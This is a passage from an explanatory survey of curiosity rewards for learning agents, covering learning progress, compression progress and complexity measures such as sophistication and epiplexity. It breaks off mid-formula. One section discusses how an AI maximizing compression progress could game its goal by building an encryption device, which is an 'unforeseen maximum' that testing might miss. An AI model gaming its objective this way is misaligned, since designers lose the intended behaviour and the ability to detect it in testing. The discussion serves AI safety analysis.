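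These results support monitoring learning over many observations, particularly in a changing environment. They are weaker evidence against information gain, because in their experiments Wang and colleagues measure Bayesian surprise as the change in a model's prediction for the next output, not in its beliefs about the parameters. In the digit test, the comparison measures also relied on a model that expects outputs to vary smoothly, but the last digit drops from 9 to 0 at every multiple of ten.

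## Learning progress: how fast predictions improve

An agent can gain many bits of information by being misled and then corrected, and end up predicting no better than it did at the start. Learning progress measures the improvement itself:

progress = average error earlier − average error now

where both averages cover the same activity. For an agent without the seed, the squared error stays at 0.25 on both the fair-coin and keyed streams, so its progress is zero. The constant stream gives some progress over the first few bits and then none. An unknown-bias coin gives progress until almost all of the remaining error is noise.

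Schmidhuber's 1991 system put this into practice with a "confidence module", a network that learned how large the world model's error usually was in each situation. After each observation, the program updated both networks and paid the controller

reward = expected error before the update − expected error after it

The controller tried to maximize its total reward over time. Schmidhuber tested the system in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The world model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the controller soon concentrated on states where the model could still improve. Schmidhuber later extended the idea from prediction to compression, measuring progress by the number of bits saved.

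### Comparing like with like

If a robot measures progress by comparing its latest errors with those just before, regardless of activity, it can easily count a change of activity as progress. When it switches from the fair coin to the constant stream, for example, its error drops from 0.25 to 0, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, argue that rewarding this measure makes a robot concentrate on switching between activities instead of practising any of them.

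Schmidhuber's system avoided this by comparing errors in the same situation. Oudeyer and colleagues object that comparing errors just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance. The comparison also fails for a learner that memorises examples immediately, because the learner's error on a memorised example disappears even if the example was noise.

Their own system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors over a longer period and within a group of similar situations. It works as follows:

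1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers: its sensor readings, its action, and the readings that followed. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences, the program cuts it in two along one sensor or action setting. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor, trained only on experiences from that region, and its own list of squared errors.
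4. The program calculates progress in each region as ē(t − 15) − ē(t), where ē(t) is the average of roughly the last 25 errors and t counts visits to that region alone.
5. The robot considers a set of possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and usually takes the action whose region shows the most progress. Now and then it acts at random.

They first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds. Sounds in one range of frequencies made a toy move randomly, sounds in another made it jump to the robot, and sounds in a third made it stop. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was impossible when the toy moved randomly and easy when it jumped to the robot. When the toy stopped, the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds, so predicting it was harder but learnable.

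The robot tried everything for about 250 actions, then concentrated on making the toy jump, and later on making it stop. It rarely chose the sounds that made the toy move randomly. Over 100 runs, it learned the harder predictions about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. The random robot was ahead at first because the curious robot spent its early time on the easy case.

### The robot on the play mat

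In the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put the program into a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, but it could not walk. Three sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to predict what these sensors would read after each action, and at first it did not know which actions worked on which toys.

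In the run they describe most fully, the robot first acted at random. It then spent a period just looking around, followed by periods of biting in all directions and bashing without looking at the toy. Next it looked around one of the toys, then repeatedly bit the toy that could be bitten, and finally bashed the toy that could be bashed.

Each run on the real robot took nearly a day, so the researchers trained a simulation on several thousand of its actions and ran it 200 times. Every simulated robot reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% reached one of successful bashing. In 34% of runs, the robot looked around first, then went through misdirected biting and bashing before the well-aimed versions. Biting usually came before bashing.

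Nobody programmed this order, but the choice of movements helps explain it. Looking has two adjustable settings, biting has three and bashing has four. Prediction error should fall soonest for the movements with the fewest combinations to learn.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Cutting experience into regions one setting at a time becomes impractical when each observation is an image with thousands of pixels. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a neural network instead. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains two networks. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation o and action a. The error model g predicts how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made. When the agent sees the next observation o′, its reward is

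reward = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, f(o, a))

where MSE is the mean squared error over all the pixels, and g forecasts the logarithm of the earlier version's error.

After every action, the program adds the latest error to a short queue, about 100 errors long in most of the experiments. At regular intervals it trains the dynamics model on past observations and the error model on the queue. The queued errors all predate the latest update, so the error model stays one version behind the dynamics model.

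If the previous version had a typical error of 0.2 and the current one has 0.1, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. For the fair coin, both errors are 0.25 and the reward is zero. A drawback of the logarithm is that an improvement from 0.0002 to 0.0001 also earns 0.69, so an agent can earn as much by slightly improving a nearly perfect prediction as by halving a large error.

Hou and colleagues prove a connection between this kind of reward and information gain. They assume that the log-probability of the data under a model is −c log MSE plus a constant, where c is half the number of observations in the simplest case. They define the reward as the average log error under the agent's prior, minus the log error of the best-fitting model. Then

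reward ≥ information gain / c

with information gain in natural units, and the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof combines two inequalities. The best-fitting model explains the data at least as well as the models in the posterior do on average, and the logarithm of an average probability is never less than the average of the logarithms.

They describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, so that a larger reward means a larger gain. The theorem does not establish this, because a lower bound lets the reward exceed the gain by different amounts in different cases. Suppose an agent compares two models on 20 observations, so c is 10. If it gave them even odds and one has an error 7.4 times smaller, the reward is 1.0 and the information gain is 1 bit. If it gave the better model only a 1% chance and that model's error is 2.2 times smaller, the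 reward is lower, at 0.78, but the gain is much higher, at about 6.2 bits.

The theorem also averages over the agent's prior beliefs, while the program averages over the stored errors of one network, so the theorem's guarantee does not directly apply to the program. A simpler design would save the previous network and test both networks on the same observation. Hou and colleagues reject this because the difference between the two results could be negative even when the agent has gained information. But their proof works only if an earlier model fits the data better than the current one, which is impossible if the current model fits best, as they assume in practice.

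The experiments are stronger evidence for the method. Hou and colleagues repeated Mavor-Parker and colleagues' test with predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits. LPM's rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, which subtracts the predicted noise, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds until then. Jiang and colleagues' temporal-distance bonus kept giving higher rewards to the random pairs.

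They then tested exploration in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, averaging over ten runs. With random static on one wall, LPM visited 1,434 places, more than any other method. It also came first, with 1,340, when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle. Without noise, the temporal-distance bonus did slightly better than LPM, visiting 1,276 places against about 1,269.

In a task with a simulated car and no added noise, LPM fell further behind. It covered 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed, while rewarding disagreement between several networks covered 91%. After Hou and colleagues added an action that produced random observations, LPM covered 67% and disagreement covered 61%.

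LPM had the highest score in four of six Atari comparisons. When idle actions produced random photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method with the best score on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* fell to zero when the photographs were added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began earning points within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation needed at least 40 million.

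### Telling progress from chance

An agent that forecasts a 0.5 probability of heads for a fair coin has a constant error, but many predictors must pick one outcome. If the agent guesses heads or tails, it is wrong half the time on average, and the number of mistakes varies by chance. The proportion of mistakes in a window of 20 flips has a standard deviation of √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. The difference between two separate windows has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.16. An agent that makes 12 mistakes in one window and 9 in the next will record progress of 0.15 without having learned anything.

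These differences average out to zero, so the coin gives no reward in the long run. But an agent that always picks the activity with the most apparent progress partly selects for luck. If it monitors ten fair coins, the highest apparent progress among them will typically be about 0.24.

Lengthening the windows reduces the chance difference between them only slowly. Getting the typical difference down to 0.01 takes 5,000 flips per window, and an agent may finish learning something long before it has filled two such windows. Real progress can also be very small. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the expected squared error falls by only about 0.0002 between flips 81–100 and flips 101–120. The chance difference between those windows is about 0.08, nearly 400 times as large.

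### Should getting worse count as progress?

When an agent forgets a skill, or the rules of a task change, its error rises and its progress becomes negative. An agent that seeks progress will then avoid the task just when it has something to learn there. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose ignoring the sign:

absolute progress = |average error earlier − average error now|

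Some researchers argue that using learning progress to guide exploration works better in machines and also fits some studies of human exploration. The practice is common in machine learning. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes methods that prioritize the tasks on which performance improves or worsens most.

Using the absolute difference stops chance differences from cancelling out. For two windows of 20 fair flips, the average absolute difference is about 0.13, and it stays there however long the agent watches. Skills the agent can perform without error score zero, so once the agent has learned everything else, the coin is the most rewarding activity left. This is a milder form of the noisy-TV problem. Treating deterioration as zero only halves the coin's score, to about 0.06.

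Using the absolute value of progress also rewards an agent for forgetting and relearning. If its error rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0, ordinary progress adds up to zero, while absolute progress adds up to 0.5. Total ordinary progress on an activity can't exceed the agent's starting error, but total absolute progress has no such limit.

An agent can keep much of the benefit by averaging before it takes the absolute value. In a variant from Schmidhuber's 1991 paper, a network learns the average change that training makes to the world model's prediction in each situation, and the reward is the size of that average. Changes caused by a fair coin go in both directions and cancel, while consistent changes in one direction remain.

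*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 intrinsic rewards in a setting where some things keep changing. In one test, the agent chose among two noisy sources of numbers, one constant source and one that drifted slowly. It did best by watching the drifting source, because its estimate there kept going out of date. Oudeyer and colleagues' signed measure performed poorly. Linke and colleagues explain that rewards requiring improvement can mislead agents in changing environments, but they also caution against simply rewarding agents when their predictions get worse.

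In these experiments, the best results came from rewarding the size of each change to the predictor's weights, provided that the predictor adjusted its own learning rate. This reward drew the agent to the noisy sources when learning rates were fixed, but to the drifting source when they were self-adjusting. For example, a predictor that always moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest flip of a fair coin will keep moving by an average of 0.05 per flip forever. One that estimates the chance of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2), after h heads in n flips, moves by only about 0.005 per flip after 100 flips, because each new flip counts for less.

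### Plateaus and activities not yet begun

If a source keeps repeating the same 1,000 random bits, an agent can only guess the first 1,000, so its expected progress on them is zero. After that, an agent with a good memory can predict every bit. An agent that gives up after 500 bits never discovers the pattern. Waiting longer would help here, but the agent would then waste as much time on every fair coin, since the two sources look identical until the pattern repeats.

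Past progress also gives an agent no basis for ranking tasks on which it has not yet succeeded, as Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, point out. For tasks it has tried, the record may be noisy or out of date. They also ask when an agent should practise whatever task will improve most next, assuming that it could forecast this accurately. They give three conditions that together are sufficient:

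- All tasks matter equally.
- Practising one task does not immediately change performance on another.
- Practising a task does not change how much the agent can learn later.

Most education does not meet the last condition. A child gains little from learning the alphabet at first, but needs it to learn to read.

### Estimating how low the error can go

Another approach compares the agent's current error with an estimate of the lowest error it could reach. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) does this when choosing training examples for a model. It first trains a separate model on a set of held-out data, and then scores each example by its reducible holdout loss:

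reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of the holdout model

Loss is the error that training is meant to minimise, such as surprisal. For the fair coin, both models have a loss of 1 bit, so the score is zero. The keyed stream also scores zero, because the holdout model cannot infer the seed either. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a new model starts with a loss of 1 bit and a well-trained holdout model averages 0.47 bits, so the score starts at 0.53 bits on average. It falls to zero as the new model learns. Individual scores can be negative. If the first flip is tails, the holdout model's loss is 3.3 bits and the score is −2.3 bits.

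Reducible loss also works during a plateau. A holdout model trained on several thousand bits of the repeating source would predict it perfectly, so the source would score 1 bit per flip before the current model had made any progress. But someone must already have collected those bits, and an agent entering an unfamiliar building has no such data. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) notes that the estimate becomes more accurate as the held-out set grows. A pattern will also look like noise if the holdout model is too weak to learn it.

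Large sequence models can improve their predictions from examples in their input, without retraining. With little compute, it therefore seems possible to measure how much an observation helps by comparing predictions with and without it in the input. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that, in general, prediction errors obtained this way cannot give an unbiased reward for learning progress when actions affect later situations. When actions have no such effect, as in choosing which examples to label, it proves that suitable rewards do converge to the true progress.

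### Forecasting progress on untried tasks

An agent with thousands of possible goals cannot measure its progress on each one by practising it. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a small language model to estimate its own chance of success at any goal described in words. The estimator learns from recent attempts, and the program keeps earlier versions of it. Progress on a goal g is then

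|C_now(g) − C_past(g)|

where C is the estimated chance of success. Since the estimator treats similar descriptions similarly, success at growing one plant also raises its estimate for other plants.

MAGELLAN, which estimates an agent's chance of success at each goal, was tested in a text-based world where the agent picks up objects, grows plants and raises animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants in its food chain. Only about one goal in a thousand involved raising a carnivore. Among the methods that did not use expert-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached a 90% success rate in every category. On goals absent from training, its estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average. Tracking each goal separately gave an error of 0.53, because that method set the chance of success to zero for any goal the agent had not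 tried.

MAGELLAN still uses past progress to predict future progress. In one test, the researchers replaced all the goals when the agent had mastered the easier categories and was making no progress on the rest. MAGELLAN then had no advantage over tracking each goal separately, since both methods had to search at random for something new to learn. A method that used expert-made groups found new goals faster, because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group.

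Pappalardo and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge to guide this search. Before training starts, the language model estimates which tasks should help with which others, and which skills suggest the agent is ready for a new task. The program combines these estimates with absolute learning progress. They tested it on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools.

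When only one goal counted, the combined method reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, compared with 2% for absolute progress alone, and placed a furnace in 79%, compared with 0%. Much of this gap reflects the value of knowing the prerequisites, because the progress-only method had no way to rank the other 255 goals as practice. When all goals counted equally, the two methods performed about equally well for an agent limited to basic actions. For an agent that could reuse whole skills as steps in new tasks, the combined method averaged a 31.3% success rate, compared with 25.5% for progress alone.

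## Compression progress and the encrypted-stream objection

Learning progress compares an agent's errors on one activity at two different times, whereas compression progress covers everything the agent has ever observed. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives an agent four instructions:

1. Store the entire history of observations, actions and rewards.
2. Spend some computing time looking for shorter descriptions of that history.
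3. Whenever the description gets shorter, generate an intrinsic reward proportional to the number of bits saved.
4. Choose actions that maximise the total of these rewards.

Schmidhuber calculates that if half of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stored 6 bits each, a person could store a lifetime of experience at about 100,000 bits per second. That rate is comparable to a film of reasonable resolution.

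When a new compressor replaces an old one, the reward is

compression progress = C(old, h) − C(new, h)

where h is the agent's history and C is the number of bits a compressor needs to reproduce it. C covers the compressor's model as well as whatever the model leaves unexplained. Otherwise an agent could copy its whole history into the model and appear to need no further bits.

Both compressors have to be measured on the same history because the history keeps growing. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 flips of the unknown-bias coin at one bit each, then learns that the coin lands heads nine times in ten. If it has seen 2,000 more flips by then, the new compressor needs about 1,410 bits for all 3,000, which looks worse than the earlier total of 1,000. But the old compressor would have needed 3,000 bits for the same flips, so the progress is about 1,590 bits. Dividing by the length of the history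 doesn't fix this, because the average code length per observation would fall whenever the agent moved from the fair coin to the constant stream, even if its compressor hadn't improved.

The constant, fair-coin and keyed streams score about zero, as they do for learning progress. But unlike most prediction-based measures, compression progress allows the compressor to be any program. The digits of π look random to a learner that tries to predict each digit from the last few, but an agent that found the short program for them would save almost all the bits it had used to store them.

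For Schmidhuber, something is beautiful to an observer if it has a short description given what the observer already knows, and interesting while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions of it. His theory needs an observer with limited computing power, because one that always had the shortest description could never improve on it.

### Science, music and jokes

Schmidhuber applies the theory to many human activities, including science and music. Newton's law of gravity is a short program that compresses the record of every falling apple, and Einstein's theory then compactly explained many of the exceptions. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row offers nothing more to compress, while one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems random, so listeners should prefer something in between. Twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied its principles,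 which Schmidhuber takes as a sign that they can find regularities other listeners miss.

Jokes and artworks often join familiar things in a way that reveals something they share, so the combination takes fewer bits to describe than its parts did separately. Schmidhuber also recalls learning to juggle and seeing an "idiotic grin" in the mirror at each improvement. The lecture *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) presents a drawing of a woman's face whose features follow a simple grid. Most viewers notice that the features fit together, though few can see how without the grid.

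These examples are anecdotes, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. He proposes testing the theory by having people learn a predictable sequence of events and rate how rewarding the learning feels, then checking whether their ratings peak when their predictions improve fastest.

A writer for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that most creativity is the opposite of simplifying. Fractal patterns may help explain the appeal of a Jackson Pollock painting, but viewers admire the painting, not the equations. Schmidhuber's theory can partly accommodate this, since the pleasure is supposed to come from finding regularities while looking. It has more trouble explaining why people return to paintings they know well. Schmidhuber can say that these paintings remain beautiful after they stop being interesting, but in his theory the reward comes only from interest.

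### Partial versions in machines

The implementations Schmidhuber lists approximated compression progress. They include the 1990 system that rewarded prediction errors, the 1991 system that rewarded improvements in prediction, and the 1995 system based on information gain. In 1997 he added a pair of competing programs that proposed small computations and bet on the results. When the two disagreed, the machine ran the computation and the loser forfeited its bet to the winner, so each program could gain only from regularities that the other had not yet learned.

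Running two compressors on an agent's entire history is slow, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Schmidhuber left to future work the question of when an agent can measure its progress accurately without these repeated evaluations.

### A device that encrypts zeros

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an encyclopedia entry on AI safety, he proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI. During questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed out that the AI could pursue that goal more effectively by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of bits and later reveals the key. He recounts the exchange in MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

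A common way to encrypt a message is to flip its bits wherever a pseudorandom generator outputs a 1. If the message is a million zeros, the encrypted version is the generator's output, which is the keyed stream (d). An agent without the 128-bit key can't distinguish it from coin flips and needs a million bits to store it. Once the device displays the key, the agent can replace the stream with the key and an instruction to decrypt a million zeros, which takes little more than 128 bits. It also has to store the decryption program, but only once.

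The agent has made nearly a million bits of progress, and the device can choose a new key and start again. The device has to generate the keys itself, because the agent's history would already contain any keys the agent chose. After a thousand rounds the agent knows exactly what kind of stream to expect, but it can't use this to compress the next one until it sees the key, so it never gets bored with the source as it normally would.

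It is hard to get much more reward than the device gives. The agent's lifetime reward equals the number of bits it used to store its observations when they first arrived, minus the number its final compressor needs for the whole history. Reward is therefore highest for data that look random on arrival and later turn out to have a very short description. A sensible compressor never uses much more than one bit to store one bit, so the total reward can't be much more than one bit per bit observed. The device gives over 99.9% of that. Physics gives far less, since a camera pointed at a falling apple mostly records leaves, changing light and sensor noise, and the law of gravity shortens only the description of the apple's path.

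Steve Rayhawk made a related objection the same year, which appears in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010). In his example, an agent stores 2n bits from a pseudorandom generator, then looks up the n-bit seed and saves about half the space. Increasing n makes the saving as large as one likes, but most people would find the exercise very dull.

Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a reply. Neither Arbital nor MIRI records what he answered at the summit. He probably knew of Rayhawk's version by 2010, because Looks thanks him for discussing the paper. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) and an earlier version from the same year, *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), restate the theory without discussing encryption.

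### Whether the key improves the compressor

A defender of the theory could argue that the key is new data, whereas the formula rewards only better compressors. Suppose the old compressor already included a routine that tries every 128-bit string in the history as a key to any stretch it can't otherwise compress. Once the key arrived, this compressor could encode the stream in little more than 128 bits. The old and new compressed lengths would be the same, so the progress would be zero.

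This is correct for that agent, but a neural network that has to adjust its weights before it can use the key does change its compressor, and it receives the full reward. The result depends on whether the routine that finds keys belongs to the compressor or to the procedure that improves the compressor, and the formula doesn't specify which. The agent could also build devices that scramble the zeros in a slightly different way each time and reveal the method along with the key. If the routine did not cover the new method, the agent would have to improve its compressor in every round, which would take perhaps a few hundred bits out of a million.

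The argument also rules out too much. A student who reads about Newton's law in a textbook is receiving new data too, and a theory of curiosity should be able to count that as progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do count it. They call an object interesting in context when adding it to an agent's compressed history "unlocks new descriptions" of what the agent has already stored, as a key does for an encrypted stream.

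Their paper shifts the theory from past progress to future progress, because an agent must decide where to direct its effort before it knows the result. They ask how likely more computing is to shorten an object's description further. Under two broad assumptions about which objects occur, they prove that this chance falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, measured on an abstract time scale that grows faster than any computable function. To check this with realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in the minimal language Brainfuck. Again, the remaining reductions in description length shrank as the time since the last reduction grew.

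An agent that followed this rule would soon give up on the keyed stream if nobody was going to reveal the key, because it would never make any progress on compressing the stream. But if a device had just revealed a key, the agent would have made more progress there recently than anywhere else, and the rule would send it back to that device.

### How much an unlimited reasoner could gain

*Looks* calculates the value of a seed to agents that can use very slow programs. If C counts only the length of a program, having the seed doesn't make the program shorter, because the agent can instead store the first 128 or so bits of the stream, with an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces them and then print the rest.

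Schmidhuber also gives a version of C that adds one bit each time the running time doubles. *Looks* estimates that the seed then saves about log n bits, which is 7 bits when n is 128. This estimate seems to leave out the bits needed to store the start of the stream. Trying 2¹²⁸ seeds takes about 2¹³⁵ steps, so C for the slow program is 128 bits for the start of the stream plus 135 for running time, or 263 bits. With the seed, C for a million-bit stream is 128 bits plus about 20 for running time, so the seed saves about 115 bits. By any of these calculations, an agent with unlimited computing power gains at most about 128 bits per key instead of nearly a million.

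The exploit therefore depends on limited computation, as does the theory. Even a fast computer can't try every 128-bit seed, and the device could always use a longer one. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents that can't do such searches. An agent that could do them would also find the shortest description of falling apples as soon as it had enough observations, so it wouldn't need a reward for continuing to look.

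### Weighting what the agent compresses

Looks proposes weighting progress by the importance of the data. One way to write this is

weighted progress = Σ w(d) × [C(old, d) − C(new, d)]

where d runs over the parts of the agent's history and w(d) is the weight of each part. Pseudorandom sequences would have a weight of zero, while books and pictures of human faces would have positive weights. Looks admits that this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical. He also thinks it describes people better, since we care about faces and relationships before we start to compress anything, and even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience.

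The weights keep the agent from getting rewards for encrypted zeros, but someone has to choose them, and that means deciding what is worth learning. Compression progress was attractive partly because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

The weights can also fail in new ways. If pictures of faces have a high weight, the device can encrypt them. Each one looks like static until the key arrives and reveals a face, which has a much shorter description. Arbital describes this as a general problem with adding penalties to a goal: the next-best option is often a close variant of the one the penalty ruled out.

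Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a similar objection, that an agent should judge an object by its content and not only by its record of past progress. They answer that taking content into account amounts to choosing a prior. An agent that recognises a mathematical proof can expect steady progress on it, while one that recognises noise can expect progress to stop early. Such a prior helps the agent forecast how far something will compress, but not judge whether compressing it is worthwhile. An agent that recognised the encryption device would correctly forecast enormous progress.

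Weights can also come from a language model, which has learned human judgements about what is worthwhile from its training text. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because what teaches a person something may not teach a machine anything. That is a good reason not to use human interest to forecast a machine's progress, but a weaker objection to using human judgement to decide which progress matters.

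### A poor description of interest and an unsafe goal

Rayhawk and Looks use their example to show that compression progress doesn't match human interest. People enjoy breaking codes, and the first decrypted stream might well intrigue someone, but the thousandth would not, although it saves just as many bits. A discovery can also interest people while saving very few bits, as when Claude traced the numbers behind the elliptic-curve standard to a generator started from a clock. People cared because the finding made a deliberate backdoor less likely.

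The counterexample is compatible with the weaker claim that people lose interest in things that no longer offer any progress. Schmidhuber's examples of darkness, white noise and the overplayed song support this weaker claim but don't show that more progress always means more interest.

*Looks* raises a problem separate from encryption. Schmidhuber says that a viewer should move their attention around a painting in the order that gives the most total pleasure. But experiments suggest that people discount a reward r that is t units of time away to roughly r/(1 + t), which makes their preferences change as rewards get closer. For example, someone may prefer 15 units of pleasure in seven days to 10 in five days, but after five days would take the 10 immediately. Such a person can't stick to the best order. *Looks* suggests that people therefore prefer experiences that can't be consumed too quickly,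 even if those experiences offer less progress in total.

Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns safety. Arbital uses the exchange to illustrate an "unforeseen maximum", where a designer chooses a goal because the best ways they can think of to achieve it are good, but the AI finds a more effective way that they never considered. Schmidhuber thought of art and science, and Arbital suggests that people overlook options like the encryption device because they search for plans they would find attractive. Testing may not reveal the problem, because an AI that can't yet build such a device might do science as its best available option, then stop once it becomes more capable.

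This is a strong objection to making compression progress an AI's only goal, which Arbital reports that Schmidhuber proposes. But Schmidhuber's paper combines curiosity with rewards for external tasks, for example by adding the two, and explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity might do harm. Adding them gives only limited protection, because a device that produces a million bits of progress per round could easily outweigh a task worth a few points. Capping the curiosity reward would prevent this, provided the agent couldn't remove the cap.

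Neither conclusion depends on the other. A measure could match human interest perfectly and still be dangerous as an AI's only goal, because people can find a disaster fascinating. Compression progress could misdescribe human interest and still be useful to a small robot exploring a building, because the robot cannot make an encryption device.

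## Separating structure from randomness in data

An agent can make nearly a million bits of compression progress on an encrypted stream of zeros while learning only a 128-bit key. One could instead count the bits in what the agent has learned, which means measuring the structured part of data separately from the random part.

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can't separate structure from randomness, because both are highest for noise. Finzi and colleagues give the example of shuffling the pixels in pictures of animals. This makes the pictures harder to compress, but a learner can no longer learn anything from them about fur, legs or eyes.

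### Sophistication and effective complexity

The computer scientist Moshe Koppel introduced a measure called sophistication in the late 1980s. In its simplest version, one describes a string x in two steps, by naming a set S that contains x and then saying which member of the set x is. The second step takes log₂|S| bits if x is a typical member, with no special features that would allow a shorter description. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program for a set in which x is typical:

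sophistication(x) = the smallest K(S) for which K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small allowance. In other words, the randomness deficiency of x within the set must be less than c.

Sophistication is low for both a string of a million zeros and a string of a million coin flips, as one would want. The set containing only the string of zeros qualifies for the first, and the set of all million-bit strings qualifies for the second. A very short program can generate either set.

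Sophistication should be high for a rich object. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post, suggests as an example the theorems accepted by Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Predicting which statements are theorems takes a great deal of mathematics, but a short program can generate them all by trying every possible text and keeping whatever Lean accepts. A large random sample of theorems up to some length is typical of that set, so its sophistication is at most the length of Lean's checker plus a few extra lines. Sophistication therefore reflects almost none of the mathematics a human would need to predict which statements are theorems.

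The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a closely related measure, effective complexity. It separates a string's regularities from its random features and counts only the information needed to describe the regularities, which are expressed as a probability distribution. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) defines the measure formally and proves that random strings have low effective complexity. A string of zeros also scores low, and so does the sample of theorems, for the same reason as before. Gell-Mann and Lloyd let the user decide which regularities matter, so a linguist and a printer could assign different values to the same page.

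### Logical depth and predictive information

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures a program's running time instead of its length. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* roughly defines the depth of a string as the number of steps its shortest program takes to run. This gives the desired answer in all three cases. A string of zeros is shallow because the program that prints it finishes quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and only has to copy it out. The short program for the theorems has to check a vast number of texts, so the theorems are very deep unless a faster program of similar length exists.

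However, an output can also be deep because of computation from which an observer learns nothing. For example, a program might scramble a number a billion times before printing each bit. If no shortcut exists, its output would be very deep, but it could look exactly like coin flips to anyone without the program.

In 2001 William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby proposed predictive information, the mutual information between a sequence's past and its future. It is zero for a fair coin, because past flips don't help predict later ones, and for a constant stream that the observer already knows to be constant. With the unknown-bias coin, past flips help predict later ones only by revealing the bias. After n flips the predictive information is about ½ log₂ n bits, less a small constant, or roughly 9 bits after a million flips.

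Bialek and colleagues showed that the growth of predictive information depends on how much there is to learn. If a source has d unknown parameters, predictive information grows as (d/2) log₂ n, where n is the number of observations. It can grow much faster, as a power of n, if no finite list of parameters describes the source, as when an observer has to learn the shape of an arbitrary smooth curve. Predictive information is an attractive measure of richness, but it assumes unlimited computing power. An observer that knows Lean's rules and has unlimited time could work out every theorem in advance, so seeing some of them would not help it predict the rest.

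### Why nobody can identify a highly sophisticated string

Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a fixed bound. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about Kolmogorov complexity.

If a set of proof rules never proves false statements, then for any large enough number L, it cannot prove that a specific string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. Suppose it could. A program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one that established this for some string, and print that string. The program would need to contain only the rules and L, which takes about log₂ L bits to write down, so for a large enough L it would be shorter than L bits. But no program that short can print a string with complexity above L.

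The same bound applies to sophistication, up to a constant. The set containing only x always qualifies in the definition, so the sophistication of x can't be much greater than its Kolmogorov complexity, and proving that x has very high sophistication would also prove that it has very high complexity. According to Finzi and colleagues, the bound is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas leading AI models store terabytes.

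Many objects that look intricate also have low sophistication. Two fluids form complicated swirls as they mix, but with unlimited computing, a short program for the laws of physics could reproduce them from some random starting data. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* finds that when a string's effective complexity exceeds a sharp threshold, its depth must be astronomically large. A measure that is high only for such strings is of little use to an agent choosing what to study.

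Finzi and colleagues show that the simplest fix, counting only programs that finish within a time limit, fails. In the standard definition of sophistication, a description consists of a program and its input, and the program must halt on every input. This rule stops the program from being a general-purpose interpreter, with everything about the string placed in the input. But with a time limit, one can add a timer to the interpreter so that it always halts. The same small program then works for every string, so all strings have the same low sophistication.

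### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", in January 2026. It applies the time limit to models of a source of data instead of to descriptions of one string. A model P is a program that can generate possible datasets and calculate the probability of any given one, in each case within T steps. For a dataset X from the source, the best model P* is the one that minimises

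|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

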